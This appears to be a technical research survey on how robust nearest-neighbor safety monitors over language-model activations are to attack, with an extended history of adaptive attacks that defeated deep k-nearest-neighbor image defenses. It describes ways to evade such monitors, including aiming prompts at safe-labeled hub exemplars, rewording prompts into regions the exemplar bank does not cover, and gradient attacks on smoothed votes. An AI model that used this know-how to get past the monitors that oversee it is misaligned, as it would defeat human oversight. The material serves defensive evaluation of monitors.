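When k exemplars vote, the verdict depends on which k are nearest. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how this divides the space into convex regions, one for each possible set of k neighbors. With n exemplars, up to k(n − k) constraints define each region. A bank of 100 exemplars with k = 13, as in kNNGuard, has about seven quadrillion possible sets, and each set's region has up to 1,131 constraints. In a space with thousands of dimensions, practically every one of those sets is the nearest 13 for some point.

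In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to determine whether a move of a given length can change a plain vote. For Euclidean distance, they found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. They also proved that, under widely believed assumptions, every algorithm's running time must depend steeply on k. If distance is instead the sum of absolute differences, the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

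None of this protects the monitor, because an attacker can use a move that works even if it isn't the shortest. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) compared two ways of finding short moves against a plain nearest-neighbor vote over 2,000 images of two digits. One method solved quadratic programs for the 50 most promising regions. For 100 test images, it took 2 hours with one neighbor, 11 with three and 44 with five. The other method used gradient descent on a smooth approximation of the vote and took about five minutes in each case. With one neighbor, its moves were about 10% longer than the shortest possible, but with three and five they were slightly shorter than those of the slower method.

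For larger k, the practical goal is to find upper and lower bounds on the shortest distance. Any move that changes the verdict is an attack, and its length is an upper bound. A lower bound is a form of verification because it proves that no shorter move can work. Wang and colleagues get both from the same quadratic programs. Every valid solution to a program gives an upper bound, and every valid solution to its dual, a companion problem that puts a weight on each constraint, gives a lower bound on the move to that safe exemplar.

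The simplest dual solution puts all its weight on one constraint, and its meaning is geometric. To end up closer to safe exemplar h_j than to unsafe exemplar h_i, the activation has to cross their bisector, which is at distance

C_ij = (‖q − h_j‖² − ‖q − h_i‖²) / (2‖h_j − h_i‖)

or 0 if this is negative. With one neighbor, the move to a safe exemplar's cell must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest of its bisectors. The smallest such distance over all safe exemplars is a lower bound for changing the verdict. In the example with one unsafe exemplar, this gives (13 − 5) / (2 × 4) = 1, which is exact. With two, the bisectors are at distances 1 and 0.89, so the bound is still 1 although the true distance is 1.12. Looking at each bisector separately misses the extra cost of crossing both at once.

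The bound extends to any odd k. Let m = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes in a majority. For each safe exemplar, the calculation takes the m-th largest C_ij over the unsafe exemplars. The bound is the m-th smallest of these values. Both steps use m because the attacker has to bring m safe exemplars into the vote but can leave up to m − 1 unsafe ones there. For a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe exemplars, the calculation requires 2,500 values of C_ij and no optimization.

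Wang's team calculated both bounds on images of the digits 0 and 8, averaged over 100 test images:

| Neighbors | Lower bound (verification) | Upper bound (best attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 3.64 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

The upper bound is 10% above the lower bound with one neighbor and 73% above it with nine. The attacks' moves are longer with nine neighbors, but this may be because the attacks became worse at finding short moves, not because the classifier is much harder to fool. The lower bound does not increase, and the shortest move that changes the verdict could be anywhere between the two bounds.

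### A radius from the monitor's own distances

A simpler lower bound uses only the distances from the prompt to the exemplars, which the monitor already computes. For odd k, let m = (k + 1)/2, and let u_m and s_m be the distances to the m-th nearest unsafe and safe exemplars, respectively. Ignoring ties, the plain vote is unsafe exactly when u_m < s_m.

Barceló and colleagues prove this by growing a ball centered on the prompt's activation until it contains m exemplars of one class. The ball then contains at most m − 1 exemplars of the other class, so at most k exemplars in all. The m exemplars are therefore among the k nearest and form a majority.

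Now suppose the activation moves a distance r. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any exemplar changes by at most r. The m unsafe exemplars that were within u_m are still within u_m + r. Only m − 1 safe exemplars could have been closer than s_m, so all the others are still at least s_m − r away. The vote remains unsafe as long as u_m + r < s_m − r, which means

r < (s_m − u_m) / 2

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which no movement of the activation can change the verdict. If the monitor requires some number a of unsafe votes out of k instead of a majority, the same argument works with u_a and s_(k−a+1) in place of u_m and s_m, respectively.

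In the example with the activation at (1, 2), the distances to the unsafe and safe exemplars are √5 and √13, or about 2.24 and 3.61. The certified radius is 0.68, while the exact distance to the boundary with one unsafe exemplar is 1. The certified radius is smaller because the activation is 2 units above the line through the exemplars, which lengthens both distances and reduces the difference between them. At (1, 20), the boundary is still 1 unit away, but the certified radius shrinks to 0.10.

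This weakness matters for language models because most of an activation's distance from a small bank may lie at right angles to the exemplars. Half the gap can then badly understate how far the activation has to move. The bisector bound avoids this problem because the right-angle part adds the same amount to both squared distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The bound is also never smaller than half the gap. To use it, an operator only has to store the distances between exemplars as well.

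The same reasoning covers KCD, whose score is the difference between two such distances. A move of length r changes each distance by at most r and the score by at most 2r. The certified radius is therefore half the score's margin over the threshold τ:

r = (score − τ) / 2

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 gives a radius of 0.10, measured between compressed and rescaled activations. To get a radius for the original activation, the operator has to divide by the largest factor by which compression and rescaling can stretch a distance. If that factor were 20, the radius would be 0.005.

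Cosine distance needs a conversion first, because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Take three directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Each neighboring pair has a cosine distance of 0.29, yet the outer pair is at distance 1, more than the two steps combined. For vectors of length one, a cosine distance d corresponds to a straight-line distance of √(2d), which does obey the inequality. The certified radius becomes

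r = (√(2d_safe) − √(2d_unsafe)) / 2

where the two cosine distances are those to the m-th nearest exemplar of each class. The distances of about 0.7 that Ronchetti measured between short prompts and their neighbors give an idea of the scale. Suppose 13 neighbors hold a plain vote, the seventh nearest unsafe exemplar is at 0.65 and the seventh nearest safe one is at 0.75. The straight-line distances are 1.14 and 1.22, and the radius is 0.042, or about 4% of the length of the scaled activation.

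kNNGuard weights its votes by closeness, so the formula for a plain vote doesn't apply. A more general method is to add r to every unsafe distance, subtract r from every safe distance and take the vote again. No move of length r can produce a lower score, because moving unsafe exemplars away or safe ones closer never raises it. The certified radius is the largest r for which the monitor would still flag the prompt. Take the earlier example of an unsafe exemplar at cosine distance 0.2 and safe ones at 0.4 and 0.5, with a threshold of 0.5 and no other exemplars nearby. After conversion to straight-line distances, the radius is only about 0.02. Even this covers just one of the nine layers, and the monitor's text score can override them all.

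Certificates of this kind are strongest at the exemplars. If a prompt's activation coincides with an unsafe exemplar, a one-neighbor monitor's certified radius is half the distance to the nearest safe exemplar. The boundary is exactly that far away if no other unsafe exemplar is closer to the midpoint between the two. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) prove in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* that a one-neighbor classifier is the most robust one possible on its stored data, provided that the attacker's changes keep each stored point within its Voronoi cell. That condition makes the result nearly true by definition. The result doesn't extend to new prompts, which were far from their closest exemplars in Ronchetti's tests.

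### From activations back to prompts

An attacker can move an activation only by editing tokens, and each edit makes it jump, so the attacker can't shift it by 4% in a chosen direction. The size of the jump has no fixed relation to the size of the edit, since a single word can reverse what a sentence asks for. A prompt can therefore have a large certified radius and still be one word away from a different verdict.

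Ordinary differences between prompts can be much larger than these radii. A radius of 4% corresponds to a turn of about two degrees. On a task of checking answers against source passages, Ronchetti compared the average activation of the bank's short acceptable inputs with that of new acceptable inputs. For new short inputs, the cosine similarity was 0.84 in one model and 0.91 in the other. For inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, it fell to 0.18 and 0.06, so the averages were nearly at right angles. The longer inputs probably also differed in subject, so length may not explain the whole shift.

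Certifying the prompt itself would mean proving that no small edit changes the verdict. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why this is hard. First, nobody has a workable definition of a small neighborhood of prompts that also respects meaning. Second, when standard methods track the possible effects of a change through a deep model, their errors build up until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

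Kezins's team therefore worked in activation space too, using trained classifiers with flat boundaries. They drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the classifier's score at the lowest-scoring corner of each box. If that score was above the threshold, the classifier would flag everything in the box. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

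That result rules out a guarantee for the boxes, but it doesn't provide an attack. The worst corner combines the least favorable value in every dimension, and there may be no real prompt near it. Kezins and colleagues could not convert such points back into text. They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the toxic activations and estimated how much of each distribution the classifier would catch. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the estimates were 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT, an older language model. These estimates apply to toxic activations drawn at random from the fitted distributions, but an attacker can search for prompts that the classifier misses.

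Most points in activation space don't correspond to any prompt. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call all other points holes. They studied activation steering, in which someone with access to the model's internals adds a vector directly to its activations. They proved that, with probability one over the model's random starting weights, the steered activation exactly matches no prompt's activation. They also searched for matches in three open models and found none. The move that a quadratic program finds also changes the activation directly, so it will almost certainly end in a hole.

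This protects a monitor less than it may appear to, because the attacker can use any prompt whose activation lands in the passing region, not just one that hits the exact point the program found. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The prompt must also make the model produce harmful output, and the number of prompts that meet both conditions can't be determined from the certificate or the count of possible prompts.

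Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so in principle a disguised harmful prompt can always be distinguished from a harmless one. But the difference may be tiny or lie in the thousands of directions that don't affect the order of the neighbors. A monitor that only counts the neighbors' votes will then miss it.

A radius in activation space therefore doesn't bound the difficulty of a real attack from below or above. An attack can be easy despite a large radius, because a simple rewording may move the activation far beyond it. When the radius is small, there may still be no working harmful prompt just across the boundary.

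Image classifiers have a similar problem, although attackers can change pixels almost continuously. Sitawarin and Wagner note that when a classifier compares a network's internal features, linear constraints on those features are no longer linear in the pixels. Attackers then can't apply the quadratic programs to the image, so they use gradient search instead. Kim and colleagues cite attacks that fooled certified image classifiers with changes that were numerically large but barely altered what the picture showed. The certificates were still valid because these changes fell outside the certified radius.

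A certified radius protects against small numerical disturbances, such as rounding differences from running the same model on different hardware. To check whether it is relevant to attacks, an operator can reword flagged prompts without changing their meaning and measure how far the activations move. If ordinary rewording moves them ten times as far as the radius, the certificate covers only a small part of what an attacker can do.

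## Do more exemplars or more neighbors make the monitor robust?

The two easiest things to change in a nearest-neighbor monitor are the number of exemplars in its bank, n, and the number of neighbors, k. Whether raising either one makes it more robust to attack depends mainly on how cleanly the labels divide the activation space. If safe and unsafe activations are well separated, enough exemplars will make even a one-neighbor monitor robust. If they overlap, adding exemplars while k stays fixed can make the monitor easier to fool, even though its accuracy stays high.

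Most of the theory goes back to Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They write η(x) for the probability that an input at point x has label 1, which here means unsafe. The robustness radius ρ(f, x) of a classifier f is the distance from x to the nearest point where f gives a different verdict. Robustness at radius r is the share of inputs for which this distance is at least r:

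R(f, r) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≥ r]

A monitor that flags everything is perfectly robust, so a second measure, astuteness, also requires correctness. Astuteness is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which its robustness radius is at least r.

Finite-sample robustness is the value of R for a bank of a given size, and distributional robustness is the value R approaches as the number of exemplars grows without limit. A builder can fix a shortage of exemplars by collecting more, but if distributional robustness is low, more exemplars will not help and the builder has to change the rule.

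### Mixed labels and a fixed k

For a fixed k, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that the robustness radius at x shrinks to zero (in probability) as n grows, under three conditions:

- inputs are spread continuously, so no single point has positive probability
- η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so both labels occur at x
- η changes continuously near x

The finite set of activations that prompts can produce doesn't strictly meet the first condition, but a continuous spread is a reasonable approximation.

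The proof concerns a tiny ball around x. With enough exemplars, the ball contains many separate clusters, each big enough to supply all k neighbors for a point at its center. Any one cluster has a small chance of having all k labels unsafe and a small chance of having all k safe. Given enough clusters, both will happen somewhere in the ball, so the attacker needs only a tiny move to reach a point with the other verdict.

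Suppose a random 5% of the exemplars in an unsafe region are labeled "safe". With one neighbor, the monitor passes one spot in 20. With five neighbors, safe labels form a majority in about one group in 860, and with 13 neighbors in about one in a million. Using more neighbors makes these holes much rarer, but a large enough bank will still contain them.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of the problem. If the best possible classifier has error rate R*, the accuracy of the one-neighbor rule approaches 1 − 2R*(1 − R*) as exemplars are added. For R* = 5%, that limit is 90.5%, even though distributional robustness is zero wherever the labels mix.

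Harmful and harmless labels can mix in an exemplar bank because annotators make mistakes, which relabeling fixes. Relabeling doesn't fix the mixing that occurs because annotators disagree about borderline requests, or because the last token's activation hardly differs between a harmful prompt and a harmless one.

When labels are certain, a fixed k is enough. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved this for points x where every spot within r of x lies at the center of a ball that contains a share p of all inputs, all with the same label. For a large enough n, the robustness radius at x is then at least r with high probability. Their sufficient bank size is at least 10,000 and also at least

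c⁴ / ((k + 1)² p²)

where c is roughly 8(d + 1) for activations of d numbers. With d = 2,560, k = 13 and p = 0.1, this comes to about 90 quadrillion exemplars. Even with d = 10 it is about 33 million. The bound is surely loose, and a much smaller bank may do well in practice, but the theorem gives no assurance for a bank of 100 or 1,600.

### Letting k grow with the bank

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also showed that a nearest-neighbor vote can cope with mixed labels if k grows quickly enough, at a rate of at least

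k ≈ √(d n log n)

As n increases, the vote then becomes robust wherever the best possible classifier is robust. With high probability, it has robustness radius r at x if η stays on one side of 1/2 by a small margin throughout the ball of radius r around x and among the neighbors of every point in that ball. With this many neighbors, the label average is close to its expected value in every group of k neighbors, so an attacker has no accidental clusters to find. Accuracy requires far fewer neighbors, because a few such clusters hardly affect the average prompt.

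The following values are for activations of 2,560 numbers. They leave out the theorem's constants and its margin.

| Exemplars in the bank | Neighbors required |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 |
| 1,600 | 5,500 |
| 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 3.9 million | 390,000 |

Below about 26,000 exemplars, the formula gives a k larger than the bank. At 26,000, every exemplar votes on every prompt, so the monitor always gives the same verdict, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. Compressing the activations to 256 numbers, as KCD does, doesn't solve this for a small bank. With 2,000 exemplars, the formula gives a k of about 1,970, while KCD uses the 50th neighbor.

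Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call this k too high for practical use, and they leave open what happens between a fixed k and √(d n log n). *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) narrows the gap from below with an example in which k proportional to log n grows too slowly. For accuracy alone, it is enough that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Robustness takes more neighbors because the vote has to be right throughout a neighborhood of each point, not just at the point itself.

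In small experiments, a few more neighbors seem to help. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* ran the same approximate attack against one-neighbor and three-neighbor classifiers on nine datasets with at most a few dozen dimensions. On every dataset, the moves it found were longer with three neighbors, by 7% to 123%. Some of this increase may come from the attack getting worse at finding short moves, as in the comparison of digits 0 and 8.

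### Removing exemplars instead of adding them

Since the trouble comes from exemplars with opposite labels lying close together, a builder could remove some of them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri designed a one-neighbor rule that does this in four steps:

1. For each exemplar, average the labels of its nearest exemplars. If the average is clearly on one side of 1/2, it gives a confident label.
2. Mark the exemplar if its own label matches the confident one and every exemplar within distance r has the same confident label.
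3. Keep the largest set that includes all marked exemplars and in which opposite labels are more than r apart.
4. Give each new input the label of its nearest remaining exemplar.

They proved that, with high probability, this rule is robust at points that lie well inside a region with a clear majority label and have enough inputs within a small distance τ. They give the robustness radius as r − 2τ, which appears to be twice what their argument supports. If two opposite exemplars are just over r apart, the boundary lies halfway between them, so the radius can't be much more than r/2. The same reasoning gives r/2 − τ in general.

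Small banks can't meet the theorem's conditions. The share of inputs within τ must be at least on the order of d log n / n. For 1,600 exemplars and 2,560 dimensions this is about 12, and a share can't exceed 1, so the guarantee covers no prompts. For a bank of 100 exemplars, the experiments' settings also require step 1 to average the labels of 113 neighbors, more than the bank holds.

The experiments used far fewer dimensions relative to the number of exemplars. The rule beat the ordinary one-neighbor rule at every attack size on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset and on an abalone dataset with seven measurements per animal. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels and 2,000 exemplars, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* notes that these attacks were not the strongest possible.

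That paper proposes a simpler method, adversarial pruning, which removes as few exemplars as possible so that any two left with opposite labels are at least 2r apart. The builder links each safe exemplar to every unsafe one closer than 2r, then finds the smallest set of exemplars whose removal leaves no links. With two labels, a standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly.

The four-step rule approaches the robustness of the most accurate classifier, which may itself be fragile. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) illustrates this with an example in which the more likely label alternates between strips narrower than r. The most accurate classifier follows the strips, so every input is within r of the other verdict and its astuteness is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time and never changes its verdict,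 so its astuteness is 1/2. Pruning is instead designed to maximize astuteness. A safety monitor built this way could flag or pass a whole mixed region, and an operator may not accept the resulting errors.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by a nearest-neighbor vote approaches this best possible astuteness as the bank grows, provided that k/n shrinks to zero. If the classes are more than 2r apart, k = 1 is enough without pruning. In their tests on the two-dimensional synthetic data, the astuteness of the one-neighbor rule approached 1 without noise, and 0.8 with noise and pruning, as they added exemplars.

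One-neighbor rules have also done well on real images. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) found that, on average across 135 tasks of telling two kinds of image apart, the one-neighbor rule was more accurate under attack than networks trained with TRADES, a strong method that trains on attacked images. This is good evidence that a small k isn't always fragile. But the attacker in such tests can change the image only slightly, while someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole prompt.

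The pruning experiments also show that adding exemplars can reduce robustness. The researchers added correctly labeled attacked copies of the stored examples and measured how far an attacker then had to move an input. With one neighbor, the distance fell on eight of nine datasets, by as much as 39%, probably because attacked copies lie close to the other class and create more of the close pairs with opposite labels that pruning removes. Pruning increased the distance on all nine, by 19% to 369%, though by less than 40% on two of the three image tasks.

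### How densely must the bank cover each class?

Separation between the classes helps only if the bank has exemplars near every part of each class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, calculated how near the exemplars must be. They assume that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. Let R be the smallest distance from either surface to the boundary midway between them, and suppose an attacker can push a point up to ε off its surface.

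The pushed point is at least 2R − ε from the other class. If every point on a surface has an exemplar of its own class within δ, the pushed point has one within δ + ε. The one-neighbor rule is therefore correct whenever δ + ε ≤ 2R − ε, or

δ ≤ 2(R − ε)

If two flat sheets are 2 units apart, so that R = 1, and an attacker can push a point 0.5 units, then every point on the sheets needs an exemplar within 1 unit. A grid of about 225 exemplars is enough for a square sheet 20 units wide, but a ten-dimensional sheet of the same width would need a grid of about 10¹⁵.

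The number of exemplars needed depends on the dimension of the surface, not the surrounding space. When exemplars are dense, their Voronoi cells stretch far out at right angles to the surface, so the extra dimensions do not require more exemplars. This fits the earlier finding that a plain vote ignores movement at right angles to the exemplars.

A larger bank covers a high-dimensional surface only slightly better. Going from 50 exemplars per class to 800, a 16-fold increase, cuts the spacing between exemplars by 75% on a two-dimensional surface, but by only 24% on a ten-dimensional one and 9% on a 30-dimensional one. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri cite work by Amsaleg and colleagues, who found that attacks on nearest neighbors become more effective as the data's intrinsic dimension rises.

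When an attacker rewords a prompt, the new activation may stay on the unsafe surface but land where the bank has no exemplars. The nearest stored prompt may then be a safe one. A few exemplars from an uncovered kind of request probably help more than hundreds from kinds the bank already covers.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

High dimension also makes "nearest" less meaningful. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, one for each of the d numbers in the activation. If the numbers vary independently, the sum grows in proportion to d, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √d. All exemplars therefore end up at almost the same distance from a prompt, an effect called distance concentration.

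If an activation consists of 2,560 independent, normally distributed numbers, the distances from one prompt to the exemplars typically differ from their average by about 1.2%. The nearest of 100 exemplars is only about 3% closer than average. Moving the activation about 6% of the way toward a typical safe exemplar would make that exemplar the nearest.

Real activations are less extreme because their numbers vary together. With 2,560 independent numbers, the average cosine distance from a prompt to the nearest 13 of 100 exemplars would be about 0.97, but Ronchetti measured about 0.7. About 30 independent numbers would give that distance. This is a rough estimate, since clusters of similar prompts could also produce a distance of 0.7. But even a 30-dimensional surface would be far too large for any of these banks to cover densely.

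Hubness is a related problem. In high dimensions, a few exemplars, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbors of very many prompts, and others are neighbors of almost none. To see why, measure all vectors from the average activation:

‖q − h‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖h‖² − 2q · h

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every exemplar, and q · h averages to zero over many prompts. An exemplar with a small ‖h‖, near the center of the data, is therefore closer than most other exemplars to prompts of every kind.

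A hub labeled safe votes to pass many prompts that have little in common with it, and an attacker who knows the bank can aim prompts at it. Mislabeling one hub can also affect many verdicts. Unsafe exemplars that are never among a prompt's nearest neighbors make the bank larger without adding protection. kNNGuard subtracts the average activation and uses cosine distance, which removes the effect of ‖h‖, but hubs can have other causes.

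Operators can check for hubs by running a varied sample of prompts and counting how often each exemplar is among the k nearest. With 100 exemplars and k = 13, an exemplar is among the nearest for 13% of prompts on average. One that appears for 60% is worth inspecting, as is a group of unsafe exemplars that never appears.

### What happened when MTK's bank grew

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of bank size directly. They ran MTK with equal numbers of safe and unsafe exemplars on one model, Llama 2 7B, against three published jailbreak methods.

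| Exemplars per class | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.838 |
| 800 | 0.938 |
| 1,200 | 0.912 |
| 1,600 | 0.906 |

Increasing the bank from 200 to 800 exemplars helped a great deal with two of the attacks and only slightly with the third. Zhang and colleagues report marginal gains beyond 800, but their figures show that the AUROC peaked at 800 for all three attacks and then declined. The decline may not mean much, because filling the bank from different sources changed the AUROC by as much as 0.11 in another of their tests. A drop of 0.03 could therefore come from the particular prompts they added.

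They also found that averaging over more of the nearest safe exemplars improved detection up to about ten, with little gain after that. They kept k at ten as the bank grew. With a fixed k, a plain vote loses its robustness as the bank grows if labels mix, although the theorem doesn't directly cover MTK's ranks and outlier detector.

These attacks were all static, so the figures measure accuracy, not robustness. The team tested MTK against adaptive attacks only at 800 exemplars per class, so the rise in accuracy up to 800 and the decline beyond it are not evidence that larger banks are harder or easier to evade.

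## What happened when deep nearest neighbors were used to defend image classifiers?

In 2018, two researchers proposed protecting image classifiers with a nearest-neighbor search over a network's activations, much as monitors in 2026 do for language models. In the first tests, the defense recovered the right label for up to 94% of attacked images. A year later, an attack designed to defeat the defense reduced its accuracy to zero. Later versions regained some robustness, mostly by retraining the underlying network.

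The defense was meant to stop adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers measure the alteration by its pixel limit, which is the most that any single pixel may change, or by its Euclidean size, which is the length of the whole change treated as a vector. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a Euclidean size of 2.8.

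### Neighbors at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) started from the idea that a network magnifies small changes from layer to layer. An altered image should therefore still have neighbors of the correct class at the early layers, even if the last layer mislabels it, so disagreement between layers would reveal the attack. MTK looks for a similar change of neighbors in jailbreaks.

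Their method, DkNN, works in four steps:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and store each layer's output with the image's label.
2. For a new image x, find the 75 nearest stored images at each layer by cosine similarity.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbors at all layers that have some other label. Call this count α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with those of several hundred labeled images held out for calibration.

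The comparison gives each label a score:

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose own count is at least α(x, j)

DkNN predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. On MNIST the network has four layers, so there are 300 neighbors. Suppose six of them disagree with the best label, and 206 of 750 calibration images have six or more disagreeing neighbors. The credibility is then 206/750, or about 0.275. These numbers are realistic, since Sitawarin and Wagner later found that about 98% agreement gave a credibility of 0.275, so most genuine digits have neighbors that agree even more.

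Calibration gives the credibility threshold a clear meaning that a plain vote share lacks. If an operator rejects every image with credibility below 0.1, at most about 10% of genuine images should be rejected, provided they resemble the calibration images. This limit doesn't apply to attacked images, because they don't come from the same source as the calibration images.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). On unaltered images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. They also ran three standard attacks. The one-step attack changes all pixels at once in the direction that most increases the network's error. The iterative attack repeats this in many smaller steps. The minimal-change attack searches for the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label. Each cell shows the accuracy of the network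 alone, followed by that of DkNN.

| Images | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Minimal-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27% → 55% | 1% → 17% | 1% → 94% |
| SVHN | 9% → 29% | 5% → 18% | 5% → 81% |
| GTSRB | 12% → 22% | 7% → 14% | 3% → 75% |

The impressive results in the last column are the weakest evidence in the table. At the setting used, the minimal-change attack stops as soon as the network's label changes, so most of the image's neighbors can still belong to the correct class. The iterative attack pushes the image further into the wrong class, and DkNN classified fewer than one in five of these images correctly. Most of its wrong answers had low credibility scores, so the defense depended heavily on rejecting images with low scores.

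### Why the first tests were too weak

All three attacks were static. They used the network's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, and ignored the neighbors. A gradient attack on the neighbors' vote doesn't work either, because the vote changes only in jumps. Between jumps its gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

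Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a month before DkNN appeared. A defense masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but gradient-based attacks fail to find them because the gradients give no useful direction. Step-like operations, randomness and very long chains of computation can all cause this. A tester who sees only that the attack failed can't tell whether the defense is robust or is masking its gradients.

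Papernot and McDaniel did try an adaptive attack, and they generously assumed an attacker who knows the training images. Their attack avoids the vote by imitating one stored image. It picks a guide image g from another class and looks for an altered image x′ whose first-layer output f₁ is as close as possible to the guide's:

minimize ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(g)‖, with no pixel changed by more than ε

The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a pixel-change limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. But the altered images the researchers displayed looked ambiguous or like a different digit, and they concluded that the attacker often had to change what the picture showed.

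Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that this objective is stricter than necessary, because the attacker only needs enough of the neighbors to belong to the wrong class and doesn't have to match any particular image. The attack also targets only the first layer and relies on the change carrying through to the later layers.

### A smooth substitute for the vote

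A stored image gets a vote if its distance from the new image is no more than η, the distance to the 75th neighbor. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this yes-or-no rule with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4u)), where u = distance − η

A stored image exactly at the cutoff gets a value of 0.5. One 0.5 units beyond it gets 0.88, and one 0.5 units inside it gets 0.12. The curve slopes everywhere, so gradient descent can find small changes to the picture that bring a stored image closer to the cutoff, even while it is still too far away to vote. The attack selects stored images from one wrong class, adds up their values at all layers, and alters the picture to reduce the total. To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner used a fixed estimate of η for each layer.

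They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and ran both adaptive attacks against it:

| Attack on DkNN | Pixel limit | Accuracy left | Mean Euclidean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | – |
| Imitating one guide image | 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 |
| Smooth substitute | 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 |
| Imitating one guide image | None | 16.0% | 3.46 |
| Smooth substitute | None | 0.0% | 2.16 |

With the same pixel limit, the choice of attack determined whether deep k-nearest neighbors (DkNN) seemed to work or clearly failed. Raising the limit to 0.3 reduced accuracy to zero. Without a pixel limit, the attack fooled DkNN on every image, with changes equivalent to altering each pixel by about 0.08.

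A credibility threshold of 0.1 blocked most of the successful attack images, but it reduced accuracy on genuine digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. The threshold still let through 28% of those images at a pixel limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't designed the attack to raise credibility.

In 2020 they improved the attack by updating η and the chosen stored images as the picture changed, moving the picture away from stored images of the correct class as well as toward those of the wrong class, and starting from several different points. The attack succeeded against every defense they tried on all 100 test images. The table gives the mean Euclidean size of the changes, so higher numbers mean a more robust classifier. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels.

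| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| DkNN, neighbors at four layers | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbors at one layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbors among compressed features from several layers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

The 2019 attack needed changes of 1.99 to fool DkNN with an ordinary network. The better attack needed 1.75, only 26% more than for the network with no defense. Adversarial training alone doubled the size of change required, and adding neighbors to the adversarially trained network made it easier to fool in all three cases. The comparison is imperfect because Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the networks with a different method from the one they used on the neighbor votes.

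They also tested a plain vote among five neighbors, using raw pixels and no network. Fooling it took changes of 2.19, more than for DkNN, though it was less accurate on genuine digits. DkNN may be easier to fool because its network magnifies small changes to a picture into large movements among its activations. A small change to the pixels can then alter the vote even when doing so requires a large movement in activation space.

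One of the 2020 results favors DkNN. The attack needed changes of 3.39 to get a wrong label with about 98% of neighbors in agreement, and 4.03 to get one with all neighbors in agreement. Changes this large were plainly visible and made the digit look partly like another one. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore thought credibility might be a good filter on MNIST, though they warned that a better attack could prove them wrong.

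### Later attacks

*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2019) trained a small neural network to predict what share of an image's neighbors would have each label, instead of designing a smooth formula for the vote. An attacker who holds the stored images can produce unlimited training data for such a network by running the vote and recording the results. The network has a usable gradient, so ordinary attacks work on it.

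On MNIST, this reduced DkNN's accuracy to 5.7% using changes with a mean Euclidean size of 1.49. The 2019 attack had reduced accuracy to 17.4% using changes more than twice as large. On SVHN, the iterative attack reduced accuracy to 17.9% when it used the original network's gradient and to 10.2% when it used AdvKNN. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 16.3% and 12.9%.

The digits altered by Li's team also had higher credibility, with a mean of 0.46 compared with 0.10 for the 2019 attack, and the alterations were smaller, with a mean size of 3.0 compared with 3.48. In one test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of attacked images but also rejected 48% of genuine ones.

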